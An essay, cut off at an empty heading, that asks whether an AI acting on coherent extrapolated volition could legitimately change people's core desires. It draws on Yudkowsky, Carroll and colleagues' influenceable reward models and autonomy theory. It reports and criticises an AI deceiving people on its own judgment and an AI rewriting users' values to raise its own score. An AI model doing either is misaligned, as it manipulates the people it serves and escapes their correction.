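# Could an idealised collective choice legitimately change what humans want?

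## What coherent extrapolated volition proposes

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what people should build a very powerful artificial intelligence to do. The AI would act on what human beings would want, where they would agree, if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the idea at length in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), while he was at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nobody knew how to build such a machine at the time, and the essay leaves the engineering aside and discusses what the machine should be for.

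Coherent extrapolated volition treats people's present wants as open to revision. Someone who knew more and had thought longer might want different things, and might even want humans to lose some of their current desires. Whether an AI could legitimately act on such a finding depends on exactly what the procedure does.

### Decision and volition

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks a friend for it, but the friend knows that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his *decision*, and the choice he would make if he knew where the diamond was, box B, his *volition*. If the friend simply handed him box A, she would be doing what Fred asked without helping him.

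The friend could tell Fred about box B, open both boxes and let him look, or just hand over B. He could also slip the diamond into A without a word, burn A, or let Fred choose badly and learn from it. These options treat Fred very differently, but all of them can start from the same correct reading of what he wants. Knowing Fred's volition therefore does not tell the friend which to choose, though this hardly matters when only a diamond is at stake.

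Yudkowsky then makes the case harder by supposing that Fred is a hunter-gatherer from an invented archipelago where nobody has heard of computers, and that someone asks him what program a powerful AI should run. To answer, Fred would need years of schooling, views on moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps a better brain. Different possible Freds would choose different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of those men as himself. Still, some of the wishes he already has are relevant. For example, he has never seen a paperclip, but he would not want a machine to cover the solar system with them.

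A procedure, or "dynamic", uses facts about Fred's mind and the world to estimate his volition. *Extrapolation* means working out what a person would want under specified better conditions, without altering the actual person. The results are the person's *idealised preferences*. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) places CEV in an older philosophical tradition of "ideal preference" or "full information" theories of value.

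### The clauses

Fred and the boxes illustrate the clause *knew more*. New facts can change more than a person's beliefs about means, though this condition looks like the mildest because it only corrects beliefs. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine Johnny, who desires to worship Jesus, and Abir, who desires to worship Allah. If both learned that neither Jesus nor Allah exists (the example stipulates this), their desires might move closer together. For many believers, worship is a *core desire*, one they hold for its own sake and that shapes many of their other aims. So correcting a factual belief can lead to a *value change*, a change in what someone wants for its own sake.

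*Thought faster* covers solutions and arguments that a person would reach with more time. For example, someone might plan to get a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would see and prefer a way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase to include thinking better, even by adding neurons.

The most important condition is that we *were more the people we wished we were*. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says that Steve hurts people and someone must stop him. Suppose the AI can inspect Fred's mind and finds that this is a rationalisation and that Fred hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes one day to hate nobody. If the AI models Fred with less hatred, the modelled Fred is horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky therefore leaves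 the killing out of Fred's volition. The modelled Fred has lost a motive that the real Fred still has, and another of Fred's own desires justifies removing it. Muehlhauser and Helm describe such desires about desires with a more everyday example, in which Mary wants cake and also wishes that she did not want it.

*Had grown up farther together* means that the AI should model how people would develop in contact with others, not in isolation, because people grow up by arguing with and imitating one another, and some of those influences make them kinder. It need not model all influences equally, and Yudkowsky suggests that the most appealing trash-talk television might not deserve to be included. Muehlhauser and Helm understandably call this provision "especially vulnerable". Company shapes values, so whoever chooses the modelled people's company partly shapes what they end up valuing.

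The remaining conditions concern how far the results agree. An extrapolation *converges* when the different ways a person or a species might develop lead to the same wish. For example, someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were a nicer person, in which case his wish converges. If the answer depends on a choice he has yet to make about what kind of person to be, his wish does not converge, and the AI should keep his options open and wait.

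Different people's wishes *cohere* when they reinforce one another. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on an online reference site, gives the example that nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes would oppose a machine turning people into paperclips, but would still differ on pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent the former and leave the choice of toppings alone. Coherence depends on how strong and settled wishes are, as well as how many people share them. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a strong and settled preference among 10% of humanity might counter a minor, confused one among 60%.

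Two further clauses apply the procedure to itself. The volition should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so the AI first works out whether Fred wants a given desire to count. It should also be "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", which Yudkowsky takes as permission for the procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

### Spread, muddle and distance

An extrapolation can go wrong or give little guidance. Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of how severe these problems are, but he calls the measures ad hoc and expects better theory to replace them.

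*Spread* is unpredictability. If the best available forecast gives someone a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, his volition about the banana is spread out. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he won't want the banana if he gets it but will complain if he doesn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. At short distance, he would readily agree once it was explained. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the answer looked obvious. At long distance, he would find the wish incomprehensible. Fred's repudiation of the murder is a medium-distance result.

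These measures determine how much the AI may do. Preventing something takes less agreement than steering people into a particular future, and distance, muddle and spread weaken the case for steering faster than the case for preventing. Suppose there is an 80% probability that humanity's remote future selves attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If spread and muddle are too great, the AI should suspend itself, shut down in a controlled way or call a programmer rather than guess.

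A rule of this kind would give people's present desires some protection. It restricts long-distance instructions to "do this" the most, and replacing a core desire with one its owner cannot understand would be such an instruction. But Yudkowsky weakened this protection by partly withdrawing the rule within the same essay. Two days into writing, he decided that the rules on coherence and influence might create too much inertia, making it hard for humanity to escape the programmers' first attempt. He reclassified them as features of a pleasant future society, and allowed that they *might* also be part of the starting procedure if they did not get in the way.

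### A first step that can replace itself

The idea of an *initial dynamic* underlies that reversal. CEV is meant to start the process, and Yudkowsky does not expect humanity to use it forever. Once the AI has a workable estimate of what humanity wants, it can consider what procedure humanity would want in CEV's place. The answer might be a better way of extrapolating volitions, a legislature, a constitution, or no AI at all, in which case the system would shut itself down.

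Yudkowsky proposed CEV because he distrusts the programmers, himself included. Anyone who writes a fixed list of moral principles into a powerful machine has to get the list right the first time. Arbital gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who would have programmed in glorious death in battle. With a procedure that can correct itself, programmers only need a starting point good enough to pose a sensible question. Arbital also argues that people with rival moralities could agree on CEV, at least while nobody knows the result, just as two honest physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron may still agree to settle it by experiment.

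The same openness means that no outcome is guaranteed. Yudkowsky guesses that the successor to the initial dynamic would contain a bill of rights, but he refuses to write one in at the start because he thinks that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

Arbital also postpones CEV, making it a target for a project's *second* advanced AI. The first should be a "Task AGI", which would carry out limited jobs to get humanity out of immediate danger. Arbital considers CEV a bad first attempt because it gives an autonomous system an open-ended mission, because it involves recursion, and because even a phrase like "know more" is complicated and value-laden. The conditions are also plainer now. People would know everything the AI knew, consider all the arguments as fast as the AI could, know themselves perfectly, and have better self-control. The list no longer includes having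 grown up together. Arbital concedes that including self-control means someone has to decide which parts of a self should control the others. For example, Mary's wish not to want cake overrides her wish for cake only if wishes about her own wishes take priority.

### Indirect normativity

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the wider strategy *indirect normativity*. John Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) contrasts it with direct specification, where programmers write the right rules or goals into the machine, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. A robot ordered to let no human come to harm might put everyone into an induced coma, and each clause added to block such a reading introduces more vagueness. Under indirect normativity, the programmers supply a procedure by which the AI finds out its standards. The main difficulty, according to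 Danaher, is that a slightly wrong procedure could be devastating in a sufficiently powerful machine.

Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, lists CEV as a candidate for the best way to give an AI good values, but adds that coding it was then far beyond anyone's ability. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts CEV among its forerunners, but it does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to any coherent endpoint, and it considers many parties pursuing many goals.

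*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes the normative problem of choosing a target for an AI, the epistemic problem of discovering what people in fact want, and the dynamic problem that arises when the target changes over time. CEV tries to turn most of the normative problem into an epistemic one. Yudkowsky wants to set up the underlying question so that answering it is "a question of simple fact". Some of the normative problem remains, though, because someone must choose the conditions, for example by deciding that a calmer Fred speaks for Fred and an angrier one does not. Yudkowsky acknowledges that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The dynamic problem takes an odd form under CEV, because the AI that serves the target could also be what changes it.

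Only volition limits what the procedure may endorse. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) describes CEV as "volitional all the way down" and infers that the AI would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity approved of some benevolent deception. The paper prefers a minimum set of constraints that even extrapolated volition cannot override. The same reasoning applies to altering people, since CEV itself would contain no rule against it if idealised humanity approved.

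### From modelling a changed person to changing a real one

Extrapolation by itself changes nobody. Asked how it would work, Yudkowsky describes a series of "upgrades" to a mind: insert new knowledge, have the person sit and think for a year, see what opinions he holds after growing up for fifty. But the AI only estimates what those upgrades would do. The actual person goes to work, comes home and notices nothing. (There is one complication, which he acknowledges. A simulation might be so detailed that it was itself a person, and then the modelling would do something to someone.)

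Like Fred's friend, the AI has correctly estimated what someone would want and must still decide what to do about it. If it estimates that people would want their own desires to be different, it could bring this about in three ways.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) could give people information and time, and leave them to change their own minds. Yudkowsky leans towards giving them time, and hopes that CEV would provide "a breathing space to grow up", after which people's direct votes could replace extrapolation. He is much less keen on giving them information, and guesses that an AI that argued with humanity, or even showed its reasoning, would hurt people by doing their philosophy for them.

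Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) could alter the conditions in which people form their values. Yudkowsky imagines a CEV that chose a small set of background rules for the world, comparable to laws of nature, without managing individual lives. One present rule he would gladly lose, for example, is that people age, sicken and die. Repealing it would not immediately change anyone's desires. But people who grew up in a world without ageing would presumably come to care about different things, including in family life and ambition, and the AI could foresee this when it chose the rule.

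An AI could also rewrite desires directly. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an AI with the goal of satisfying as many human desires as possible. Building a world that suits everybody is hard, because preferences conflict between people and often within one person, so the AI takes the easier route of rewiring everyone to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground. They quote the philosopher David Chalmers's warning against an AI that fulfils our values by changing them, and recommend extrapolation as a more promising approach. Extrapolation probably does prevent this outcome, since hardly anyone's idealised self would want to live that way, but it does not rule out all rewriting of desires. Muehlhauser and Helm also describe a sociopath called Anthony, who reads about altruism and wishes that he wanted to help others. CEV could allow an AI to change Anthony at his own request, but it could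 also allow an AI to change a contented sociopath who had made no request, because it predicted that a better-informed version of him would make one.

Yudkowsky recognises and accepts this possibility. His clearest case is infants. Nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at becoming an adult human; that aim belongs to its genes and its parents. An AI that extrapolated each infant in isolation might therefore turn it into something strange, which he compares to following philosophy off a cliff. He suggests that humanity might instead define a range of acceptable starting minds and require any mind outside it to grow into one. A six-year-old, for example, would have to become an eighteen-year-old before deciding where to go next. He also calls it "a real possibility", under CEV as he understood it, that a selfish 80% of humanity could ensure that the other 20% grew up selfish too, and he declines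 to rule this out in the starting design.

He clearly dislikes the second outcome and leans towards the first. An infant has no settled adult values that growing up could displace, whereas the kind minority has values of its own and would lose them, or see its children never acquire them. But the initial dynamic has no separate rule for the two cases. Whether either happens depends on what humanity's extrapolated volitions favour.

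### What legitimacy means here

Suppose the procedure works as its designers intended and finds that humanity's idealised preferences favour changing a core desire that some actual people have and have not asked to lose. Would that finding make it permissible, and properly authorised, for an AI to make the change? Fred's boxes fall outside this question because learning where the diamond is does not change his wish for a diamond.

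A procedure or act is *legitimate* in this sense if it is permissible and properly authorised. This is a separate question from whether the result is good or whether people accept it. A neighbour who breaks in and repairs a family's dangerous wiring has done them good without authority, and a fairly elected council can pass a foolish budget. Acceptance is an especially poor guide to legitimacy when the act changes what people want. If an AI rewrote people's desires, they might sincerely approve, but the rewriting itself could have caused their approval.

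The AI company Anthropic gives a practical version of this distinction in its guidance for its model Claude. Claude is meant to judge whether a use of power is legitimate by its process (whether the methods are widely recognised as fair, or involve fraud, coercion or deception), its accountability to meaningful checks, and its transparency. Claude should also consider whether the action is broadly beneficial and whether most of those affected would endorse it. Anthropic had coups and rigged elections in mind, and these criteria are not a theory of political authority, but they show where CEV is open to criticism. An AI that followed Yudkowsky's advice and kept its reasoning to itself would do poorly on transparency, even if its rules were simple enough for anyone to learn.

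Defining what is right in terms of extrapolated volition would not close the gap between goodness and legitimacy. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* presents a theory on which asking what is right amounts to asking what one's own extrapolated decision-making would favour, and it distinguishes that theory from CEV, the proposal about what an AI should do. If the theory is true, people might learn from a sound extrapolation what is right, but not who may impose it on whom. Yudkowsky does not claim that the procedure has that standing. He writes that a CEV "has no moral authority", and that a person who disagrees with its output is under no obligation to change his mind. That position is easy to reconcile with an AI that prevents disasters and otherwise leaves people to their own opinions, but much harder to reconcile with one that changes those opinions.

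## When a change of core desires is legitimate

People often change what others want, usually without asking permission. A teacher gets a bored class interested in chemistry, and a friend talks someone out of a grudge. Other ways of changing a person are plainly wrong, even if the person ends up pleased. An AI acting on coherent extrapolated volition would have to tell the acceptable ways from the wrong ones, and it could not do so from the resulting desires alone, because both can produce the same desire.

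### Four kinds of change

Correcting a factual mistake is the mildest thing that people call changing someone's values. A man who gives to a famine charity every month stops when he learns that its director keeps the money, but he still wants to feed people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI assistants may disempower their users, does not count it as a distortion of values when someone adjusts a moral position after correcting the factual misunderstanding behind it. A correction may also change a core desire, such as Johnny's desire to worship Jesus, which depended on a belief about Jesus. Even then, nobody has done anything to Johnny beyond telling him the truth.

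Another kind of change is discovering what one already cared about. A woman who has chased a promotion for years notices that she feels relieved each time it goes to somebody else. *Who's in Charge?* also exempts this, as values clarification. But almost any new desire can look like an old one in hindsight. The researcher Nora Ammann, who argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) that human values are malleable, has a useful test, which is to ask whether the person could have ended up valuing something else. A child who hates violence may grow into a pacifist, or may come to think that only a strong state with a monopoly of force keeps people safe. If either could have happened, the child did not already hold the adult's view, and whoever steered her towards it changed her values.

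People also have desires about their own desires, called *second-order desires*. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt (1971) describes an addict who craves a drug but also wants the craving not to move him. A treatment that weakens the craving serves this second-order desire. Frankfurt contrasts the addict with a "wanton", who, as the summary *Frankfurt's Theory* explains, does not care which of his desires moves him, so the treatment would serve no such desire in him.

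Replacing a core desire is more drastic, because the person has no reason of her own for the change. She stops caring about something she valued for its own sake and starts caring about something else.

Fred's wish to kill Steve involves more than one of these. Fred believes that he wants Steve dead to protect other people. Showing him that he really hates Steve would correct a mistake about himself, and that might be enough, since he already thinks that hatred never justifies killing. But the extrapolation also reduces the hatred, because Fred hopes to hate nobody one day, which is a second-order desire. Fred imagines fulfilling it by becoming a "celestial being of pure energy", but Yudkowsky stipulates that the hope deepens over the years even after Fred learns that such beings are a myth, so it does not depend on the false belief. Reducing Fred's hatred therefore strengthens a desire that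 he wishes to have. If Fred instead came from a family that prized its feuds, and he was proud of hating Steve, the same reduction would replace something he cared about, even if it was better for Steve.

Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, Fred's regret after losing his hatred would seem to them much like his regret at picking the wrong box, and so would look like a short-distance extrapolation. I think the cases differ, because learning where the diamond is doesn't change the wish by which Fred judges the two boxes, while reducing his hatred changes the man who will later judge whether that was a good idea.

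### Which self judges

One check is to ask people afterwards whether they are glad of the change. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for "nudges", small adjustments a government can make so that one choice is easier than another. A nudge is acceptable, on their test, if it leaves people better off as judged by themselves. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2023) discusses an objection from Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul. Paul calls an experience *personally transformative* if it changes what a person values, and becoming a parent is a standard example. Suppose a government nudges a woman into having a child she did not much want. She comes to love the child above almost everything and approves of the nudge, but only because her values have changed. Open for Debate's *Nudging for Changing Selves* points out that a long campaign of subliminal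 messages or emotional blackmail might pass the same test.

Even without manipulation, a person's later approval of a change in her desires can fail to show that the change was legitimate. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2017) describes Deborah, who wants a baby but currently has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting two weeks would avoid that risk, and she would much rather wait. But if she conceives now, she will most likely love that child so much that she would not swap it for the healthy one she could have had. Her later attachment is sincere and there is nothing wrong with it, yet it seems a bad reason to conceive now.

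Giving the earlier self a veto would rule out too much, though. A man who enters therapy convinced that he deserves his own contempt might well object beforehand to becoming someone who no longer believes this. Paul also doubts that the earlier self knows enough to judge, because a person who has never had a child cannot know what having one will be like for her.

Agnes Callard's work on *aspiration* describes a way across that gap. A student might sign up for a poetry course because she senses that she is missing something. She can't yet say what is good about poetry, but hopes to learn this from the course. She acts on a partial grasp of a value and checks it as she goes, which Callard considers a rational way to acquire new values. The student does not fully endorse her future values at the start, because she does not yet understand them, but she does choose to work towards them. An AI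 could help her do this. But a prediction that someone would love poetry if made to read it would not show that she had started working towards that value herself.

Pettigrew's own solution, explained in a 2021 post for Open for Debate, is to treat a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, with the present self temporarily in charge. The present self must give future selves some weight because its choices affect them, and it may owe past selves some weight if they made sacrifices for it. The value of an outcome to the whole person is a weighted average of its value to each self. Pettigrew leaves the weights largely open, so someone who does not now want a child could still reasonably adopt one. This is a plausible account of how to choose for oneself, but it is less plausible when an outsider can decide which future selves there will be.

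### A procedure that alters its own scorer

Suppose Marta's core desire is to look after her ageing father, and an AI has two months to benefit her. It can either help her care for him or change her so that she stops caring about him and loves watching videos. By her present values, a month of help is worth 6 points and a month of videos and neglect is worth −5. By the values the AI would give her, a month of videos is worth 20. The change takes a month to work, so she keeps her present values during the first month.

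| Whose values score the two months | Help Marta | Alter Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has in each month | 6 + 6 = 12 | −5 + 20 = 15 |
| Those she had at the start | 6 + 6 = 12 | −5 − 5 = −10 |
| Those she has at the end | 6 + 6 = 12 | 20 + 20 = 40 |

If each month is scored separately, altering Marta wins by 15 to 12. But her father is worse off, and so is Marta by every standard she held when the AI started. The whole advantage comes from the second month, which Marta judges by the desires the AI gave her. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) describes satisfying preferences of this sort as shaping people instead of serving them.

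Pettigrew's weights do not remove the problem. If the original Marta's verdict on both months has weight *w* and the altered Marta's has the rest, altering her is worth −10*w* + 40(1 − *w*), which beats 12 whenever *w* is below 0.56. If the AI could make her enjoy videos ten times as much, the threshold would rise to about 0.95, and the original Marta's verdict would need nearly all the weight to rule out the change. The numbers also may not belong on one scale. As Pettigrew explains, the zero and the unit of a person's utilities are arbitrary in the standard theory, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the theory gives no direct way to compare the original Marta's −5 with the altered Marta's 20.

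In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model the problem in a general form. The usual mathematical model of a decision-making AI has one fixed reward function that scores each step. They replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each "cognitive state" the person might be in, and let the AI's actions change that state. In their main example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob does not want this at first, so he scores the first exposure at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later exposure at +100. The total is zero after two exposures and positive from the third onwards, so over three or more exposures an AI that maximises the sum of Bob's moment-by-moment scores does best by converting him and keeping him converted. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender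 systems trained to maximise engagement over time have roughly this objective.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each one either rewards some objectionable influence or makes the AI too cautious. Scoring by final values lets the AI change a person's values freely, as it did with Marta. Scoring by starting values protects Marta, but if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI met him, the AI would draw him back whenever he lost interest. Scoring by starting values can also lead the AI to change someone. Carroll and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Derek Parfit the case of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, miserable.

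They classify CEV as a "privileged reward" objective, one that scores everything by a single, supposedly correct set of values. This gives Marta some protection, because an AI that works out her idealised preferences before it acts, and from the person she already is, cannot raise its score by changing her. But someone still has to choose which values are privileged, and an AI that maximised those values could still push the actual person away from them, as with the reluctant poet. And if Marta's idealised preferences favoured a Marta who watched videos, the AI would have no reason to avoid changing her.

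The most cautious objective they consider uses a condition called *unambiguous desirability*. A policy passes only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing:

EU<sub>θ</sub>(policy) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(inaction), for every reachable state θ

Here EU<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total score as judged by the person in state θ. Altering Marta fails the condition because the original Marta would rather the AI did nothing. But in Bob's case, only inaction passes. The condition gives a veto to every self a person might become, including fanatics who would exist only if the AI created them.

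Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think this is too timid, since systems that people use every day will influence them anyway. They would let the AI pursue a person's well-being within limits on how it may change her. One limit is "reflective endorsement", which requires that the person, judging by her final preferences, not be too dissatisfied with the course of events. Another is that the different layers of her preferences, from passing urges to lasting values, should not conflict too much. The altered Marta easily meets both, since she is delighted and no longer feels torn between her father and her free time. Of the proposed limits, only a cap on how far the AI may shift her preferences would help her, but a cap restricts good changes as well as bad ones.

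We can't tell from the scores alone whether a change is legitimate. Suppose the table stays the same, but Marta is a compulsive gambler, the videos are evenings with her children, and the −5 is a hard first month without betting. Many people will now want the AI to alter her. Carroll and colleagues likewise observe that Bob's case can be given a different story with the same mathematical structure, which can make the influence look desirable. So it makes sense to ask how the change comes about.

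### Self-determination and the power to stop

Ammann proposes a procedural account, in which the legitimacy of a value change depends on how it happens, not on whether the new value is good. What matters most is how far the person determines the process herself and how far she can slow, stop or redirect it if she wants to. Ammann illustrates this with three people who all end up loving jazz.

Ammann compares three people whose feelings about jazz change. Daniel falls asleep at a concert, suspects that he is missing something, and spends several weeks listening carefully until he gradually comes to love the music. He could have given up at any point. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love the music. She may have chosen to attend the first meetings, but the cult's methods then undermine her ability to choose. Finley has no particular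 feelings about jazz until a recommender system starts showing Finley videos about it, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. Finley's falls somewhere between, because nobody coerced Finley, but Finley did not set out to learn about jazz, and a company designed the system for its own purposes.

The cases work well because a love of jazz is harmless, so the different verdicts must come from the process. But they are also easy cases, because none of the three people gives up anything very important and nobody else suffers if they stay bored by jazz.

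A button that would instantly make everyone on Earth peaceful is a harder case. Pressing it would be an extreme form of compulsory moral enhancement. Under Ammann's account, no one may press it unless some more sophisticated process could make the change legitimate for everyone involved. She accepts that a rule about process will sometimes block changes that would have been good from many points of view, but thinks that abandoning the rule risks something much worse. Following the rule could also do great harm, because people would die in the wars that continue, and they had no say either. But stopping the wars does not require the button. An AI that could rewire eight billion people could presumably disable their weapons instead, without changing their desires.

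Now suppose that each person gets a private button that makes them peaceful, and another that undoes the change. Hardly anyone would ever press undo, because a person who has become thoroughly peaceful will not want to be violent again. For the power to stop a change to be useful, people need it while they still judge by something like their old values. This favours changes that happen slowly and openly.

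Being able to stop partway can't be an absolute requirement, however, because choosing to become a parent can be legitimate even though nobody can pause parenthood. Pettigrew also describes Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his payments to effective charities once he retires. Fernando likes the offer now, but he expects that in retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Because the offer is binding, accepting it would mean giving up the power to change his mind. If that is legitimate, it is because he chose it himself and understood what he was choosing. This justification is weaker to the extent that Paul is right that people cannot understand a transformative choice in advance.

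### Where a desire came from

Ammann's conditions concern a change that is under way. An older literature on autonomy asks which of people's existing desires are really their own. Frankfurt's answer relied on second-order desires, and critics asked why those should count as the person's own unless a third-order desire backed them, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later appealed to a person's satisfaction with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance towards them. That stops the regress, but it won't help Marta, because an AI that did its work properly would leave her perfectly satisfied with her motives.

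Historical accounts of autonomy respond to cases of this kind. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines two academics, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because of values she developed over many years. Beth works just as hard because her dean had brainwashers copy Ann's values into her. Someone who examined them today would find the same motives and the same satisfaction with them, so if Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, the difference must lie in how each acquired her values. On John Christman's account, the test is whether a person would have resisted the development of a desire if she had paid attention to it. Her answer counts only if she can reflect properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes this as a stringent condition, under which endorsement is not authentic if it arises in circumstances that prevent reflection.

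Christman and Ammann agree about Daniel and Elsa but can disagree about Finley. Suppose Finley learns exactly how the recommender system worked, thinks it over calmly and doesn't mind. On Christman's account the love of jazz is probably Finley's own, but Ammann would still fault the process because Finley directed so little of it. I find Christman's verdict more natural for a taste in music. His test is riskier as a rule for an AI, because people judge their own history by standards that the same history gave them. A cult that taught Elsa to love jazz could also teach her that drugs and pressure are a fine way to learn. Christman would reply that she then cannot reflect properly, but somebody has to decide when a person's reflection has been compromised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* notes that philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy,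 but calls the general distinction between undermining influences and ordinary ones "extremely elusive".

Upbringing is the hard case for all of these accounts. Nobody chooses their first values, and a two-year-old can't redirect the process that instils them. If core desires were legitimate only when self-determined from the start, nobody's would be. Societies also shape children's values on purpose. Kanwal and Tran trace to Aristotle the idea that moral education should train desire, and point out that democracies treat teaching fairness and tolerance as part of their job. Yudkowsky thinks one person's help should not go beyond what the recipient would readily agree to, but he mentions parents and children as a "dangerous" exception that society recognises.

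Two features make ordinary upbringing easier to defend than rewriting an adult. Parents don't override settled values, since a small child has few. And a decent upbringing leaves the child able to question what she learned, so a woman raised to value obedience can decide at thirty that she doesn't. A parent who deliberately made such questioning impossible would be closer to doing what the cult did to Elsa. This helps to separate Yudkowsky's infants, who must grow into humans before deciding what to become, from the children in his other case, who are born to a kind minority but whom a selfish majority would bring up to be selfish. It doesn't settle the case of the minority's children, though, because they might also be able to question their selfishness later, and the majority could claim to be doing only what every parent does.

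Desires may be distorted before anyone tampers with them, as Jon Elster's work on *adaptive preferences* suggests. Elster argues that people often, without noticing, stop wanting what they cannot have, much as the fox in the fable decides that the grapes it cannot reach are sour. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship that extends the point to inequality, where power relations shape what people want from work, how obedient they are and how readily they stand up for themselves. If so, leaving everyone's desires alone is not neutral, because it preserves the effects deprivation has already had on them.

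Not every adaptive preference is a distortion. A pianist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching has adapted to what she can have, but few people would say she is deceiving herself. The philosopher Donald Bruckner has defended such preferences. The harder cases are people who willingly accept a life of obedience or secondary status, for example out of religious conviction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument against simply declaring such a person not to be autonomous. Doing so would imply that she has no authentic voice in the debate over whether her way of life has any merit, and a free society is supposed to include her in that debate. A better response is to give her money, schooling and a safe way to leave, which doesn't require changing her desires. If she still wants to stay, the suspicion that she merely adapted becomes much weaker.

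Another test is whether the method of persuasion would have produced any conclusion its user liked. If so, that counts against it. The cult's drugs and pressure could presumably have made Elsa love accordion music or hate her sister, so her love of jazz owes little to the music itself. Daniel's method depended on what he heard, and several weeks of listening to a dripping tap would probably not have had the same effect.

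As a definition, the test rules out some legitimate desires and allows some manipulation. People love their home towns and families largely because they happened to grow up with them, and would have loved others instead, but we don't usually think this discredits the attachment. Some manipulation also works only because of its content. A pamphlet might exploit parents' fear for their children so precisely that readers stop caring about anyone else's, and no other message would do this to them. The test is easier to defend for factual beliefs, because a method that would persuade people of anything does not track the truth, whereas for core desires there may be no independent truth to track.

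The test is still useful when applied to the persuader as well as the message. A sufficiently capable AI might find a moving argument for almost any value, each relying on its content and containing no false statement. A listener who found one of these arguments compelling would mainly learn which value the AI had chosen to argue for. Current systems are much weaker than this, but *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that brief conversations with a chatbot shifted people's moral judgements for two weeks. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) sensibly concludes that as a system gains power over what people want, their satisfaction proves less and they have a greater need for disclosure and for ways to contest and undo what the system does.

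### Applying the criteria to the three routes

CEV could lead an AI to change people's desires by giving them information and time, by altering the conditions in which they form their values, or by rewriting the desires directly. Giving people time is the easiest to defend, because they direct the change themselves and can stop whenever they like. Giving them information is nearly as easy to defend, as long as it comes from many sources and people can check it. Its legitimacy becomes doubtful if a single AI chooses which true things to tell everyone and can predict what each person will conclude. The persuader version of the content test therefore gives Yudkowsky a further reason for not wanting the AI to argue with humanity.

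Altering background conditions is harder to judge. If an AI abolished ageing, nobody could easily opt out of the resulting society, and most people would be in something like Finley's position, acquiring values they never set out to acquire. But present conditions shape values too. People who say that death gives life meaning may have seen something important, or they may be dismissing a longer life because they can't have one, and it is hard to tell which while ageing is unavoidable. It helps to ask whether the AI would still make the change if it had no effect on anyone's desires. Abolishing ageing would probably pass, because many people already want to stay healthy. A new rule whose only appeal was that it would give people different values would fail, and so would one that later generations could not repeal.

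Direct rewriting is acceptable in far fewer cases. Anthony, the sociopath who wishes that he wanted to help others, could ask for the change, take it in stages and stop partway if he disliked what he was becoming. That satisfies Ammann's conditions about as well as therapy does. Fred has the right kind of wish, since he hopes to be free of hatred, but he has not asked anyone to remove it and might want to overcome it by his own efforts. An AI could offer to help him and accept a refusal. The contented sociopath has not asked to change and does not wish to. An AI that rewrote him would be replacing a core desire without his participation or any chance for him to stop it. He might well be grateful afterwards, but that would not make the change legitimate, because the altered Marta would be grateful too.

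## Whether an idealised self can speak for the actual person

If an AI changed the contented sociopath's values, his later gratitude would not be enough to justify the change. The AI's designers might argue that a better-informed version of him, whom nobody had tampered with, would wish that he cared about other people, and that this version knows his interests better than he does. This defence relies on what philosophers call an *ideal advisor theory*, which holds that what a person has reason to want depends on what an improved version of that person would want for them. If such a theory is true, people can be wrong about what to care about for its own sake, by a standard that is still in some sense their own.

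### From Brandt to Yudkowsky

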